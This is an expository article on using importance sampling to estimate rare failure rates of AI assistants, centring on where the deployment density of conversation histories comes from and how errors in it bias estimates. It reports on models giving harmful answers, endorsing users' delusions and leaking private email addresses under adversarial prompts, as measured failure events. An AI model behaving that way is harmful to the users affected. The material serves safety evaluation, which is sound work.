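# Where the Deployment Density of Conversation Histories Comes From in Importance Sampling

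## Estimating a rare failure rate by reweighting conversations

Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution from samples drawn from another. It is useful for studying events that almost never turn up in ordinary samples, such as the failure of an insurance company or a blackout in an electrical grid. Researchers now apply it to language models, because an AI assistant may behave badly in only a few conversations per million. To estimate that rate, a developer can run an enormous number of ordinary tests, or can test mostly where failures are likely and then correct for having done so. The correction requires the probability of each test conversation in real use.

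Failure rates this small matter because language models are used so heavily. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone. At that volume, a behavior with a probability of one in a million per message would occur about 2,500 times a day. Ordinary testing gives imprecise estimates of such small probabilities. If a failure has probability ε and an evaluator runs n independent tests, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(nε) relative to the true rate. Owen (2018) calculates in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that reducing this relative error to 10% takes about 100/ε tests, or 100 billion for a one-in-a-billion event.

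### The estimator

A *history*, written h, is everything the assistant has in context when it answers: the earlier user and assistant turns, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), any stored memory and any results from tools. The assistant under test replies to the history, and a judge marks the reply as a failure (F = 1) or not (F = 0). Replies to the same history vary between runs, so each history has a failure probability, f(h).

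The *target density*, p(h), is the true probability of the history h under real use of the assistant under test. (Histories are discrete pieces of text, so "density" here just means probability.) The *failure rate*, R, is the probability that the assistant fails on a history drawn from real use:

R = Σ p(h) f(h), summed over all possible histories.

Importance sampling draws the test histories from a different distribution, the *proposal* q, which usually tilts towards likely failures. Each failure then counts not as 1 but as its *importance weight*, w(h) = p(h)/q(h). With n test histories, the estimate is

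(1/n) Σ w(hᵢ) Fᵢ.

A history that is ten times as common under the proposal as in deployment gets a weight of one tenth, and one that is rarer under the proposal gets a weight above 1.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals R. The average of a single term over draws from q is Σ q(h) · [p(h)/q(h)] · f(h). The q's cancel, leaving Σ p(h) f(h), which is R. This argument doesn't depend on n or require q to be a good choice.

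Reweighting works only if the proposal q gives positive probability to every history h for which p(h) f(h) is above zero, a requirement called *coverage*. If q can never produce some of these histories, they drop out of the sum and the estimate converges to a number that is too low. The test results alone don't reveal this error.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant sometimes endorses a user's delusion, and how often it does so depends on whether the user is socially isolated and whether they repeatedly ask for confirmation. Isolated users account for 2% of conversations and confirmation-seeking users for 1%. Both traits occur together in 0.1% of conversations, five times the 0.02% expected if they were independent. These numbers are invented. The evaluator assigns a quarter of the tests to each of the four combinations of having or lacking each trait. Within each group, the evaluator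 samples conversation histories in proportion to how often they occur in real use.

| Group | Share of real use (p) | Failure probability (f) | Share of tests (q) | Weight (p/q) | Failures per million real conversations (p × f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 25% | 0.004 | 10.0 |
| Isolated only | 1.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 0.076 | 1.9 |
| Confirmation-seeking only | 0.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 0.036 | 0.9 |
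| Neither | 97.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 25% | 3.884 | 1.0 |

The last column adds up to a true failure rate of 13.8 per million, or one failure in about 72,600 ordinary conversations. Under the proposal the average failure probability is a quarter of (0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.000001), or about 0.00255, so a failure turns up every 392 conversations. Unweighted, that would suggest a rate 185 times too high. The weights undo it:

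0.25 × (0.004 × 0.01 + 0.076 × 0.0001 + 0.036 × 0.0001 + 3.884 × 0.000001) = 0.0000138.

Coverage fails in this example if an evaluator, to avoid wasting tests on ordinary users (those with neither trait), divides all the tests among the other three groups. The estimate then converges to 12.8 per million, which is 1.0 per million too low because it omits the ordinary users' contribution.

The weights needed only the shares of the four groups because the evaluator drew histories within each group exactly as real use produces them. The probability of a history given its group was therefore the same in p and q, so it cancelled. If the evaluator also picks out the more dangerous histories within a group, these probabilities no longer cancel, and the evaluator has to know how probable each chosen history is.

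### How far the estimate can be off

An unbiased estimator is correct on average over many repetitions, but an evaluator can usually run the evaluation only once. How far a single run is likely to fall from the true rate depends on the weights. The variance of a single weighted test is Σ p(h)² f(h)/q(h) − R². Since p/q is the weight, the first term equals R multiplied by the average weight of failures as they occur in real use. In ordinary sampling every weight is 1, so to a close approximation, the proposal multiplies the variance by that average weight.

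In the example, only 7% of real failures happen to users with neither trait, but those failures carry a weight of 3.884 and account for about 95% of the variance. The average weight is 0.29, so the proposal reduces the variance by a factor of only about 3.5, even though it finds failures 185 times as often. Reaching a standard error of 10% takes 2.1 million tests instead of 7.3 million.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that splits the variance, divided by the square of the failure rate, into two parts. One comes from the scarcity of failures among the tests, and the other from the unevenness of the weights among failures. With ordinary sampling in the example, the scarcity part is about 72,600 and the unevenness part is zero. The four equal quarters reduce scarcity to 391 but raise unevenness to about 20,600. The paper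 calls the underlying fault under-coverage, which means that the proposal can produce some histories but does so too rarely for their share of real failures.

A standard remedy is the defensive mixture, in which the evaluator draws a fixed fraction α of the tests from p itself, so that no weight can exceed 1/α. If half the tests in the example come from ordinary use and half from the four equal quarters, the largest weight falls to 1.59. The variance is then 7.0 times smaller than under ordinary sampling, even though failures turn up only once every 780 conversations. The best possible division among the four groups, in proportion to p√f, makes the variance 7.5 times smaller and assigns 72% of the tests to people with neither trait. The rate at which a proposal produces failures is therefore a poor guide to its quality. Reducing the variance further requires changing how histories are sampled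 within the groups, and the probability of each history then no longer cancels from the weight.

Uneven weights also make typical estimates too low. Suppose each run consists of 10,000 tests split equally among the four groups. The group with both traits should produce about 25 failures per run. Each single-trait group produces 0.25 failures on average, and the group with neither trait, the ordinary users, produces 0.0025. In about six runs out of ten, all the failures come from the group with both traits, and the estimate centers on 10 per million. Roughly one run in 400 catches a failure by an ordinary user, which alone adds 388 per million to the estimate. The estimates still average 13.8 per million over all runs, but hardly any single run gets close to that figure by catching failures from the four groups in the right proportions.

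The problem grows with the length of a conversation. If the proposal changes the probability of every turn, the weight of a history is a product with one factor per turn. QuantEcon's *Mean of a Likelihood Ratio Process*, a teaching example in computational economics, estimates the mean of such a product, whose true value is exactly 1. With ten-step sequences and 10,000 draws from a badly suited distribution, the estimate was 0.60; with a better proposal, it was 0.99. Even with the better proposal, the variance of one sequence's contribution grows geometrically, from 66 at 20 steps to about 36,000 at 50.

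Evaluators often summarize the weights by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Owen gives a case in which 10,000 simulated software projects had an effective sample size of 4.9, with a single project carrying 43% of the total weight. A more careful proposal for the same problem cut the variance by a factor of about 1,200. The effective sample size is only a rough warning, because it ignores which histories led to failures. For the equal quarters, 10,000 tests have an effective sample size of about 2,650, but they estimate the failure rate as precisely as about 35,000 ordinary tests would. The effective sample size also doesn't reflect any heavily weighted history that the sample happened to miss.

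There is a variant for evaluators who know the target only up to a constant factor. The *self-normalized* estimate divides the weighted failures by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Σ w(hᵢ) Fᵢ / Σ w(hᵢ).

Any constant that multiplies p appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In the example, we would only need to know that the four groups are in the ratio 1 : 19 : 9 : 971. The estimate is slightly biased for finite n, but the bias goes to zero as n grows.

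The self-normalized estimate has two disadvantages. First, it requires stricter coverage: q must be positive wherever p is, even for histories on which the assistant never fails, because the denominator has to represent all of real use. The evaluator who left out ordinary users got 12.8 per million from the ordinary estimate, but the self-normalized estimate would converge to 441 per million because it would treat 2.9% of conversations as if they were all of them. Second, as Owen notes, its variance for a rare event cannot approach zero, however good the proposal. Its relative standard error is at least about 2/√n, or 2% for 10,000 tests, which would be quite acceptable here. Even with self-normalization, someone still has to specify how much likelier one history is than another.

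### Where published work gets its target

Most published work on rare outputs of language models avoids this difficulty because it studies questions for which p is a formula. In the most common case, the prompt is fixed. For example, an evaluator might ask how often a model gives a harmful reply to one prompt. The target p is then the model's own distribution over replies. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities. Anyone with access to those probabilities can therefore compute p exactly for any given reply. The proposal is typically an altered copy of the same model, and its probabilities are just as easy to compute.

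In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a model less safe by intervening on its internal activations, sample replies from this version and reweight them to match the original model's distribution. On benchmarks of misuse and misalignment, their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. Their preliminary test on 313 harmful requests shows why such a method is needed. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once using its most likely words, but to 74% at least once when it answered each 10,000 times with random sampling.

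Yang and colleagues build the proposal by adjusting the model's weights and reach verified events as rare as one in a billion. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling techniques from statistical physics to study how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. Liu and colleagues use no proposal model. They sample from the original model and repeatedly copy the half-finished replies that look most likely to end badly, tracking the probability each copy represents. This avoids computing a density ratio, but it requires restarting the true process from any point as often as needed, which is possible with a model but not with a human user.

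These estimates hold the history fixed, but the failure rate is an average over histories. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the harmful requests, without trying to trick the target model, and estimated the probabilities again. For one question, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand under the most harmful of 25 rewordings. How often a model fails in use evidently depends heavily on which wordings people send and how often they send each one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations and call for a user model of ordinary prompts "in the wild". Yang and colleagues also note that risk in deployment may average over inputs.

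In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) do average over inputs, and they choose the target distribution themselves. They defined eight input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of English words, in which each token is drawn independently from a known table of frequencies. The probability of an input is then a product of table entries. They estimated how often small models would predict a particular next token, for tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and they could check the estimates by running the models on about four billion random inputs. Their two importance sampling methods did better than the alternatives they tried. They also point out that any method of red-teaming (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave) can be turned into an importance sampling estimator if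 one can compute the importance ratios.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to school mathematics. It takes word problems with blanks for names and numbers and defines the target as the uniform distribution over ways of filling the blanks, so every problem has probability one divided by the number of problems. Failures were concentrated. In one template, about 82% of the errors of the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. A proposal that learned such patterns needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling, although most gains were far smaller and some were negligible. A uniform target is a defensible convention for arithmetic problems, but not for conversations.

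Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticize importance sampling over inputs because it requires exact input probabilities and tends to return zero for the rarest events. Their alternative searches the model's internal activations and never computes the probability of an input. But it still relies on an estimated density, because it fits a distribution to the activations that typical inputs produce, and its results are only as accurate as that fit.

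For real users, there is no table of frequencies. A developer can still compute the probability of the assistant's earlier turns, because the assistant wrote them, but not the probability of the user's turns. The closest the fixed-prompt literature comes to handling user turns is a formula that Angell and colleagues give when they sketch an extension to several turns. The opening message comes from data, and a *user simulator*, a language model that writes the user's side, supplies the user's later messages. The weights contain only the assistant's probabilities, because the same simulator writes the user's turns under both target and proposal, so its probabilities cancel. This makes the calculation easy, but the result is the failure rate among simulated users. It also gives up the main advantage of the worked example, testing isolated and confirmation-seeking users more often than they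 occur.

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of work Wu and Hilton did there, says the input distribution can be anything one can formally specify, such as the output of a generative model. That settles the computational side of the problem. Whether the generative model resembles the people who use the assistant is a separate question, and conversation logs don't settle it directly. Logs are draws from real use that a developer can replay, but they don't include the probability of each draw. An evaluator who wants to tilt the tests towards particular users and then correct for it therefore has to use an estimate of the true density p, called the *estimated target density* or p-hat. The proof of unbiasedness holds for p, and any error in p-hat passes through the weights into the estimated failure rate.

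## What the deployment distribution of conversations is

The chain rule of probability splits the target density p into a product of simpler terms. Each describes users, the assistant, or the software around it. Many of these terms cancel when an evaluator divides p by q, so it helps to write them all out before estimating any.

### The probability of a history, term by term

Suppose a conversation starts with a system prompt s and stored memory m. The user writes u₁, the assistant replies a₁, the user writes u₂, and so on up to the user turn uₖ, which the assistant now has to answer. Along the way, tools may have returned results o₁, o₂ and so on. The probability that a conversation begins with exactly this history h is

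c(h) = P(s, m) × ∏ U(uₜ | earlier text) × ∏ A(aₜ | earlier text) × ∏ E(oₜ | earlier text).

U is the probability that a real user writes a given message next, A is the probability that the assistant writes a given reply, and E is the probability that a tool returns a given result. The user terms run up to turn k but the assistant terms stop at k − 1, because the reply to uₖ is being tested. The formula is exact and assumes no independence, because each term conditions on everything earlier in the conversation. Ending the conversation counts as one of the user's options, so U also helps determine how long conversations last.

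A conversation with ten user turns needs ten replies, so it contributes ten histories, each containing the one before. If real conversations have L user turns on average, the probability that a randomly chosen reply answers the history h is

p(h) = c(h)/L.

Since h contains the assistant's own earlier replies, two assistants serving the same people have different target densities. This difference affects the main theorem in *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to resist attacks spread over several turns. The theorem bounds the trained model's risk by comparing the trained model with the original on histories that the trained model produced. Li, Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish an improvement over the original model on histories that the original produced.

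The assistant terms also depend on the settings that control how the assistant picks its tokens, so they must be computed with the settings used in deployment. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) used *Lumos*, a programming language for specifying tests of language models, to check whether adversarial prompts make the small model Qwen-3 (4B) reveal private email addresses. With replies sampled under the default settings, they put the probability of a safe reply between 0.94 and 0.99. When they counted every reply the model's raw distribution could produce, their bounds on that probability averaged 0.52 to 0.76.

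### What cancels from the weight

Suppose an evaluator simulates users who are unusually likely to provoke failures and lets the assistant under test write every reply. The assistant terms are then identical in p and q, and so are the tool terms if the test uses the real tools. All of these cancel, leaving

w(h) = constant × P(s, m)/Q(s, m) × ∏ U(uₜ | earlier text)/V(uₜ | earlier text),

where Q and V are the evaluator's replacements for P and U. The constant is the ratio of average conversation lengths. It is the same for every history, so self-normalization removes it.

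Suppose a history has two user turns, and simulated conversations are as long on average as real ones and start with the same prompts and memories. The opening message has a probability of 1 in 10 million in real use and 1 in 10,000 in the simulation, a ratio of 0.001. The assistant's reply might have a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰, because countless other wordings were possible, but that number appears in both p and q, so it cancels. The user's follow-up has a probability of 1 in 1,000 in real use and 1 in 50 in the simulation, a ratio of 0.05. The weight is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, so a failure on this history counts as 1/20,000 of a failure.

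Which terms survive depends on what the evaluator changes:

| Source of the test histories | What remains in the weight | Can the evaluator compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted users, with replies by the assistant under test | Real over simulated user probabilities | Only with an estimate of U |
| Real users or a faithful copy, with replies by an altered assistant | Original over altered assistant probabilities | Yes |
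| Logs containing an older assistant's replies | New over old assistant probabilities | Yes, with access to both models |
| Any of these, but with simulated tools | An additional ratio of tool probabilities | Rarely |

The multi-turn formula that Angell and colleagues sketch uses the arrangement in the second row. An evaluator can also change only part of the user's side. In the worked example with four groups of users, only the group shares remained in the weight. Models that combine user traits with behavior build on this result.

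The tool terms in the last row may differ between the test and deployment even when the test uses real tools. A web search can return different pages a month later, and a coding agent changes files that it will later read. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), a study at OpenAI, notes that a typical agentic session can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on or modify things outside the conversation.

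### Histories written by an older assistant

A developer's logs contain real user turns, but an older assistant wrote the replies between them. If users respond to the same text in the same way whichever model wrote it, the user terms cancel. Apart from a constant, the weight that converts old histories into new ones is

∏ A_new(aₜ | earlier text)/A_old(aₜ | earlier text), over the earlier replies.

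A developer who still has both models can run each of them over the logged replies to get the token probabilities. This is harder if a model reasons before it answers, because the probability of the visible answer is then a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, and there are far too many possibilities to add up. For their own test replies, Angell and colleagues propose taking the probability ratio for the reasoning and the answer together. This method works on logs only if the developer kept the old model's reasoning.

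A bigger problem is that the ratios multiply over turns. Suppose the old assistant answers briefly half the time and at length half the time, while the new one answers briefly 20% of the time and at length 80%. Within each style, they use the same words with the same probabilities. Each brief reply in the log then multiplies the weight by 0.4, and each long one multiplies it by 1.6. After ten replies, the weight ranges from 0.0001 (all brief) to 110 (all long), and five of each gives 0.11. The average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.36 with every reply, so 10,000 logged histories have an effective sample size of about 460 after ten replies and 21 after twenty.

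Real models also differ in their wording, which increases the average squared weight much more. If their probabilities for each token typically differ by about 10% in either direction, independently across tokens, a single 300-token reply multiplies the average squared weight by about 20, and five such replies multiply it by more than 3 million.

Researchers building dialogue systems have already faced this difficulty. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) used importance ratios to estimate from recorded dialogues how well a new way of choosing replies would perform. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018) warns that such ratios can have very high, possibly infinite, variance. A survey, *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021), describes the usual remedy, which is to cap the ratios, and an alternative, which is to simulate users. Simulation avoids the variance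 but introduces bias. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained a network to estimate the ratio between the old and new distributions instead of multiplying ratios turn by turn.

Capping introduces bias too, and the bias can be large even when the cap rarely applies. In the example with brief and long replies, capping the weights at 10 affects about 1% of the ten-reply histories in the log but removes 27% of the total weight. All the lost weight comes from conversations with at least nine long replies, which make up 38% of ten-reply histories under the new assistant.

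*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) considers only the coach's choices of tool and style, so there are few options per turn, and it evaluates each turn separately. It had to estimate the old system's probabilities by fitting a model to the logs. At most 0.29% of its ratios reached a cap of 50, which is reassuring about the variance but doesn't measure the bias. The paper doesn't claim to give an unbiased value for whole conversations. Williams and colleagues leave out the ratio and have the new model answer the old histories as they are.

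### Turns, conversations or users

The failure rate R is measured per turn, because p is the distribution of a randomly chosen reply's history. Williams and colleagues also sample user turns uniformly. Other units are equally legitimate and can give very different failure rates.

People differ widely in how much they use an assistant. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analyzed ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. After excluding people with ten or fewer messages, they found a median of 427 prompts per person, but the mean works out to about 1,030. A quarter of the people had sent 150 or fewer prompts, and a quarter had sent 1,203 or more. If every turn counts equally, a person with 1,203 prompts has about eight times the weight of a person with 150.

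Suppose 90 light users send 100 messages each, with a failure probability of 1 in a million per message, while 10 heavy users send 2,000 messages each, with a failure probability of 20 in a million. A randomly chosen message has a failure probability of 14 in a million, because the heavy users send 69% of all messages. If we instead pick a user at random and then one of that user's messages, the probability is 2.9 in a million. The expected share of users who experience at least one failure is 0.4%. A company planning how many incidents to handle needs the rate per message. For a harm that builds up in one person, such as the reinforcement of a delusion, the share of users affected is probably more informative.

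Conversations are a third possible unit. They average about six prompts in Zaman and Hoque's data, so a failure rate of 10 per million replies would mean about 61 failures per million conversations. Fewer conversations would contain a failure if failures cluster. For example, an assistant that has endorsed a delusion once may well do so again two messages later. At three failures per affected conversation, about 20 conversations per million would be affected.

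Changing the unit is easy if the evaluator can tell which turns belong together. To count users equally, the evaluator divides each history's weight by the number of turns its user contributed. But Williams and colleagues removed account-linked identifiers before their analysis, which protects privacy but prevents an evaluator from grouping turns by user. Without identifiers, it is also hard to say how precise an estimate is, because prompts from the same person are not independent draws. Zaman and Hoque's dataset, for example, has about a million prompts from only about a thousand people.

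### Memory that the assistant wrote

Stored memory carries text from one conversation into later ones, so P(s, m) depends on the probabilities of earlier conversations. The memory at the start of a user's tenth conversation depends on the ninth conversation and the memory before it, which depends on the eighth, and so on. Calculating the probability of a memory from first principles would require summing the probabilities of every history that could have produced it.

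The assistant produces much of this chain. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users' accounts in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* and found that the system had created 96% of them without an explicit request. Zaman and Hoque found a share above 95% in their larger sample. Both studies identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", so they would count entries as automatic when users phrased requests without those words, but this is unlikely to change the percentages much. In conversations where memory changed, about 9% of the user's turns triggered an update.

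The entries can also differ from what users wrote. Dash and colleagues judged only 84% of them to be directly grounded in the user's context. Zaman and Hoque found that memory tends to turn temporary symptoms into lasting diagnoses. Someone who once mentioned a week of dizziness might appear in every later history as having a balance disorder.

A new assistant that writes memories differently would therefore change later histories even if users behaved exactly as before. In principle, a developer could correct for this with another ratio, the probability that the new assistant would have written the stored memory divided by the probability that the old one would have. But that ratio accumulates over the life of the account, which makes it hard to compute, and it is harder still if no single conversation produced the memory. Zaman and Hoque quote OpenAI's 2026 description of "dreaming", a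 background process that synthesizes ChatGPT's memory from many conversations.

The practical alternative is to take memories from real accounts as given. If the evaluator doesn't select accounts by what their memories contain, the memory term cancels and the evaluator doesn't have to compute it. The resulting failure rate is for a new assistant using memories its predecessor wrote. This estimate may be accurate for the first days after a release, but it becomes less accurate as the new assistant writes its own memories.

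### Users who adapt, and products without users

The chain rule already covers one way users respond to an assistant. Suppose people ask for reassurance again with probability 0.3 after a neutral reply and 0.5 after an agreeable one. Replacing a neutral assistant with an agreeable one then lengthens the average run of such requests from about 1.4 turns to 2. The formula for c(h) accounts for this with the same U for both assistants, because U conditions on the earlier replies.

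If U itself changes, the weight for a logged history also includes a ratio of new to old user probabilities. People may discover that the new assistant is good with contracts and start to bring it longer ones, or find it cold and leave. The same earlier text then leads to different next messages, depending on which assistant people believe they are using and what they have learned about it elsewhere. Access to both models doesn't help to compute this ratio. Data from people using the new assistant would help, but it becomes available only after the assistant is in use.

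For an unreleased product, p describes conversations that nobody has had yet. It is well defined only once the evaluator specifies a product, a population and a period, such as all replies to consumer accounts in the first 30 days after release. Even then it is a forecast, and if the developer never releases the product, nobody can check it against real conversations.

If the product includes a tool that its predecessor lacked, the old logs contain no histories with that tool's results, so coverage fails and no weight can fix it. Williams and colleagues similarly point out that oversampling risky histories and then correcting for it would miss new risks that the old histories don't elicit.

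A developer can avoid the forecast by choosing a target that exists, such as last month's users and opening messages with the new assistant's replies. This target is well defined and may be close to the deployment distribution. But the evaluator still chose it, and how far it is from real use will only become clear later.

### Distributions that an evaluator writes down

Some researchers stipulate a distribution themselves rather than basing it on real use. Work on certification does this to give statistical guarantees. In Lumos, the evaluator builds a graph of questions, with edges between related ones, and assigns weights to the nodes. For a three-turn conversation, the program picks a question, moves to a neighboring question and then to another, sending the conversation so far to the model each time. In one variant, the next question depends on whether the model refused the previous one.

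This applies the chain rule again, with an invented U. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with ten neighbors each, and the program chooses uniformly without repeating a question. Every path then has a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/9, or 1 in 90,000. An evaluator could tilt this distribution and compute the weights exactly. The guarantee also requires that the tools used in a test keep no state between runs and never change their behavior, and many deployed tools don't meet this condition.

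A result of this kind applies only to the distribution it was measured on. Chaudhary and colleagues asked the vision-language model Qwen2-VL whether a right turn was possible in simulated driving scenes where the answer was always yes. It answered correctly an estimated 83.2% of the time in clear weather (95% confidence interval 78% to 88%) and 6.0% of the time in heavy rain (3% to 10%). Its overall rate would be about 45% if half of the scenes had heavy rain and the rest had clear weather, and about 75% if one tenth had heavy rain. The certificate for each kind of weather is valid in both cases, but the overall rate depends on how often it rains heavily where people drive.

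In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) bound the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt violates a requirement. Their program repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished reply, keeping one total for the probability of finished replies that satisfy the requirement and another for those that violate it. At any point, the two totals give a guaranteed range for the probability of a violation. *BEAVER* calls a prompt risky if that probability is certain to exceed 10%. It then defines a uniform distribution over pairs of a request and an adversarial system prompt, and tests 300 draws from it. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts in this distribution are risky for each of five open models.

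These models therefore leak addresses on at least 4.2% of replies under the stipulated distribution. If one in 100,000 real histories came from that distribution, those histories alone would add at least 0.42 failures per million to the real failure rate. A certificate can thus support a lower bound on R, but it doesn't supply the one-in-100,000 figure, which is a fact about deployment.

An upper bound on R requires a finite K such that no history is more than K times as probable in real use as under the stipulated distribution. R is then at most K times the certified rate. No such K exists for a distribution made up only of attacks, because it gives ordinary messages zero probability. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that anyone adopting a model can recompute the certificate for the prompts they will serve. This requires only a sample of those prompts, because BEAVER doesn't tilt the distribution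 and so needs no importance weights.

Even the word "deployment" can refer to a distribution that researchers chose. To forecast worst-case risk on new queries, Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 reworded harmful requests into 30% for evaluation and 70% for "deployment". Their forecasts were accurate, which is good evidence for the statistical method. But because the split was random, both sets came from the same distribution, so the experiment doesn't test whether the forecasts hold when real users send different kinds of requests.

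A guarantee can also hold without any usage distribution. If an assistant's failure probability is at most b on every possible history, R is at most b whatever p is. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) seek such worst-case guarantees for whole conversations in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. Multiplying the guarantees for single turns gives a weak bound for long conversations. For example, if an assistant is safe with probability at least 0.95 on each turn, the guaranteed probability that it stays safe for 20 turns is only about 0.36. They improve on this by using regularities in how conversations develop, but their formal guarantee covers only small changes to given reference messages, up to five character edits in the main experiments, which excludes most of what real users write.

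## How an error in the target density changes the estimated failure rate

An evaluator who doesn't have the true density p puts an estimate of it, p-hat, into the weights. With p̂ as the symbol for p-hat, the estimator becomes

(1/n) Σ [p̂(hᵢ)/q(hᵢ)] Fᵢ.

The q's cancel as before, so the average over many repetitions is

R̂ = Σ p̂(h) f(h),

provided that q gives positive probability to every history for which p̂(h) f(h) is above zero. R̂ is the failure rate the assistant would have if p-hat described its users correctly. As n grows, the estimate converges to R̂, and the gap between R̂ and R stays the same however many tests the evaluator runs.

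In the worked example with four groups of users, an evaluator might know how common each of the two traits is but not how often they occur together. If the evaluator multiplies the two frequencies as if the traits were independent, p-hat gives the four groups 0.02%, 1.98%, 0.98% and 97.02% of conversations, while the true shares are 0.1%, 1.9%, 0.9% and 97.1%. The estimate then converges to 5.9 failures per million, less than half the true rate of 13.8.

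With four equal quarters as the proposal, 10 million tests give a standard error of about 0.6 per million, so a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 4.7 to 7.2 per million. A billion tests narrow it to between 5.8 and 6.1. The narrower interval looks more trustworthy, but neither contains the true rate.

### The bias identity

Multiplying and dividing each term of R̂ by p(h) shows which errors matter:

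R̂ = Σ p(h) f(h) × p̂(h)/p(h).

This step requires that p-hat puts no probability on histories that never occur in real use. Now divide both sides by R. The quantity p(h) f(h)/R is the probability that a randomly chosen real failure happened on the history h, so

R̂/R = the average of p̂(h)/p(h) over failing deployment histories.

In the example, the average works out as follows.

| Group | True share (p) | Estimated share (p̂) | p̂/p | Share of real failures | Contribution to R̂/R |
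|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.20 | 72.6% | 0.145 |
| Isolated only | 1.9% | 1.98% | 1.04 | 13.8% | 0.144 |
| Confirmation-seeking only | 0.9% | 0.98% | 1.09 | 6.5% | 0.071 |
| Neither | 97.1% | 97.02% | 1.00 | 7.1% | 0.070 |

The contributions add up to 0.43, which is 5.9 divided by 13.8. Almost all of the bias comes from the group with both traits, whose probability p-hat underestimates by a factor of five. If p-hat had overestimated it by the same factor, the estimate would have been too high. The sign of the bias depends on whether p-hat gives failing histories too little or too much probability on average. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so R̂ may equal R even if p-hat is wrong on every failing history.

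Errors in p-hat that have nothing to do with failure don't affect the estimate. Suppose another evaluator gets all four group shares right but thinks 40% of ordinary users' conversations are about cooking and 20% about programming, when the true figures are 20% and 40%. If the assistant is equally unlikely to fail on either subject, the estimated failure rate is still exactly right. Yet the total variation distance between this p-hat and p (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is 0.19, compared with only 0.0016 for the p-hat that gave 5.9 per million.

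The wrong density also gives the wrong breakdown of failures by type of user. Users with both traits account for 73% of real failures but only 34% of the failures predicted using p-hat, about the same share as users who are only isolated. A developer using p-hat to decide which users need extra safeguards would underestimate the risk of having both traits.

For small errors, the identity reduces to a formula in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018). When a parameter of the density changes slightly, the relative change in a rare event's probability equals the average relative change in the density over cases where the event happens. In the example, a 1% error in the share of users with both traits changes the estimated failure rate by 0.73%. A 1% error in the share of users who are isolated but lack the other trait changes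 it by 0.14%.

A similar identity appears in off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new decision rule would perform from records of an old one, but the uncertain density there is usually that of the old rule, which is in the denominator of the weight. Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, express the resulting bias as an average under the new rule, with each outcome weighted by how far the product of the ratios of true to estimated probabilities is from 1. An error in the old rule's probabilities therefore also adds no bias where the outcome is zero.

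### Probability on histories that never occur

If p-hat does give probability to histories that real users never produce, the formula gains a term:

R̂ = R × (average of p̂/p over real failures) + Σ p̂(h) f(h), summed over histories with p(h) = 0.

The extra term can only raise the estimate. If one in 10,000 histories generated by p-hat contains a stilted message no real person would send, and the assistant fails on 8% of these, they add 8 failures per million histories to the estimate. If the evaluator also made the mistake about the two traits, the total would be 13.9 per million, almost exactly the true rate, but most of the predicted failures would be in conversations that real people would never have. Fixing only the stilted messages would lower the estimate to 5.9 per million, which is much less accurate.

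In practice, hardly any text has a probability of exactly zero, but a history may be far rarer in real use than under p̂. The ratio p̂/p is then very large, and the identity accounts for the history through that ratio, without an extra term.

The opposite error, where p̂ gives zero probability to histories that do occur, is more dangerous. The ratio p̂/p is zero for those histories, so the estimate leaves out their failures. A proposal that covers them doesn't help, because the evaluator gives every failure found on them a weight of zero.

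### What a small divergence guarantees

An evaluator can't compute the bias identity directly, because it requires p on failing histories. They might instead try to show that R̂ is close to R by showing that p-hat is close to p overall. There are several measures of closeness, and each implies a bound on R. These bounds are useful for common behaviors, but most become very weak for rare ones.

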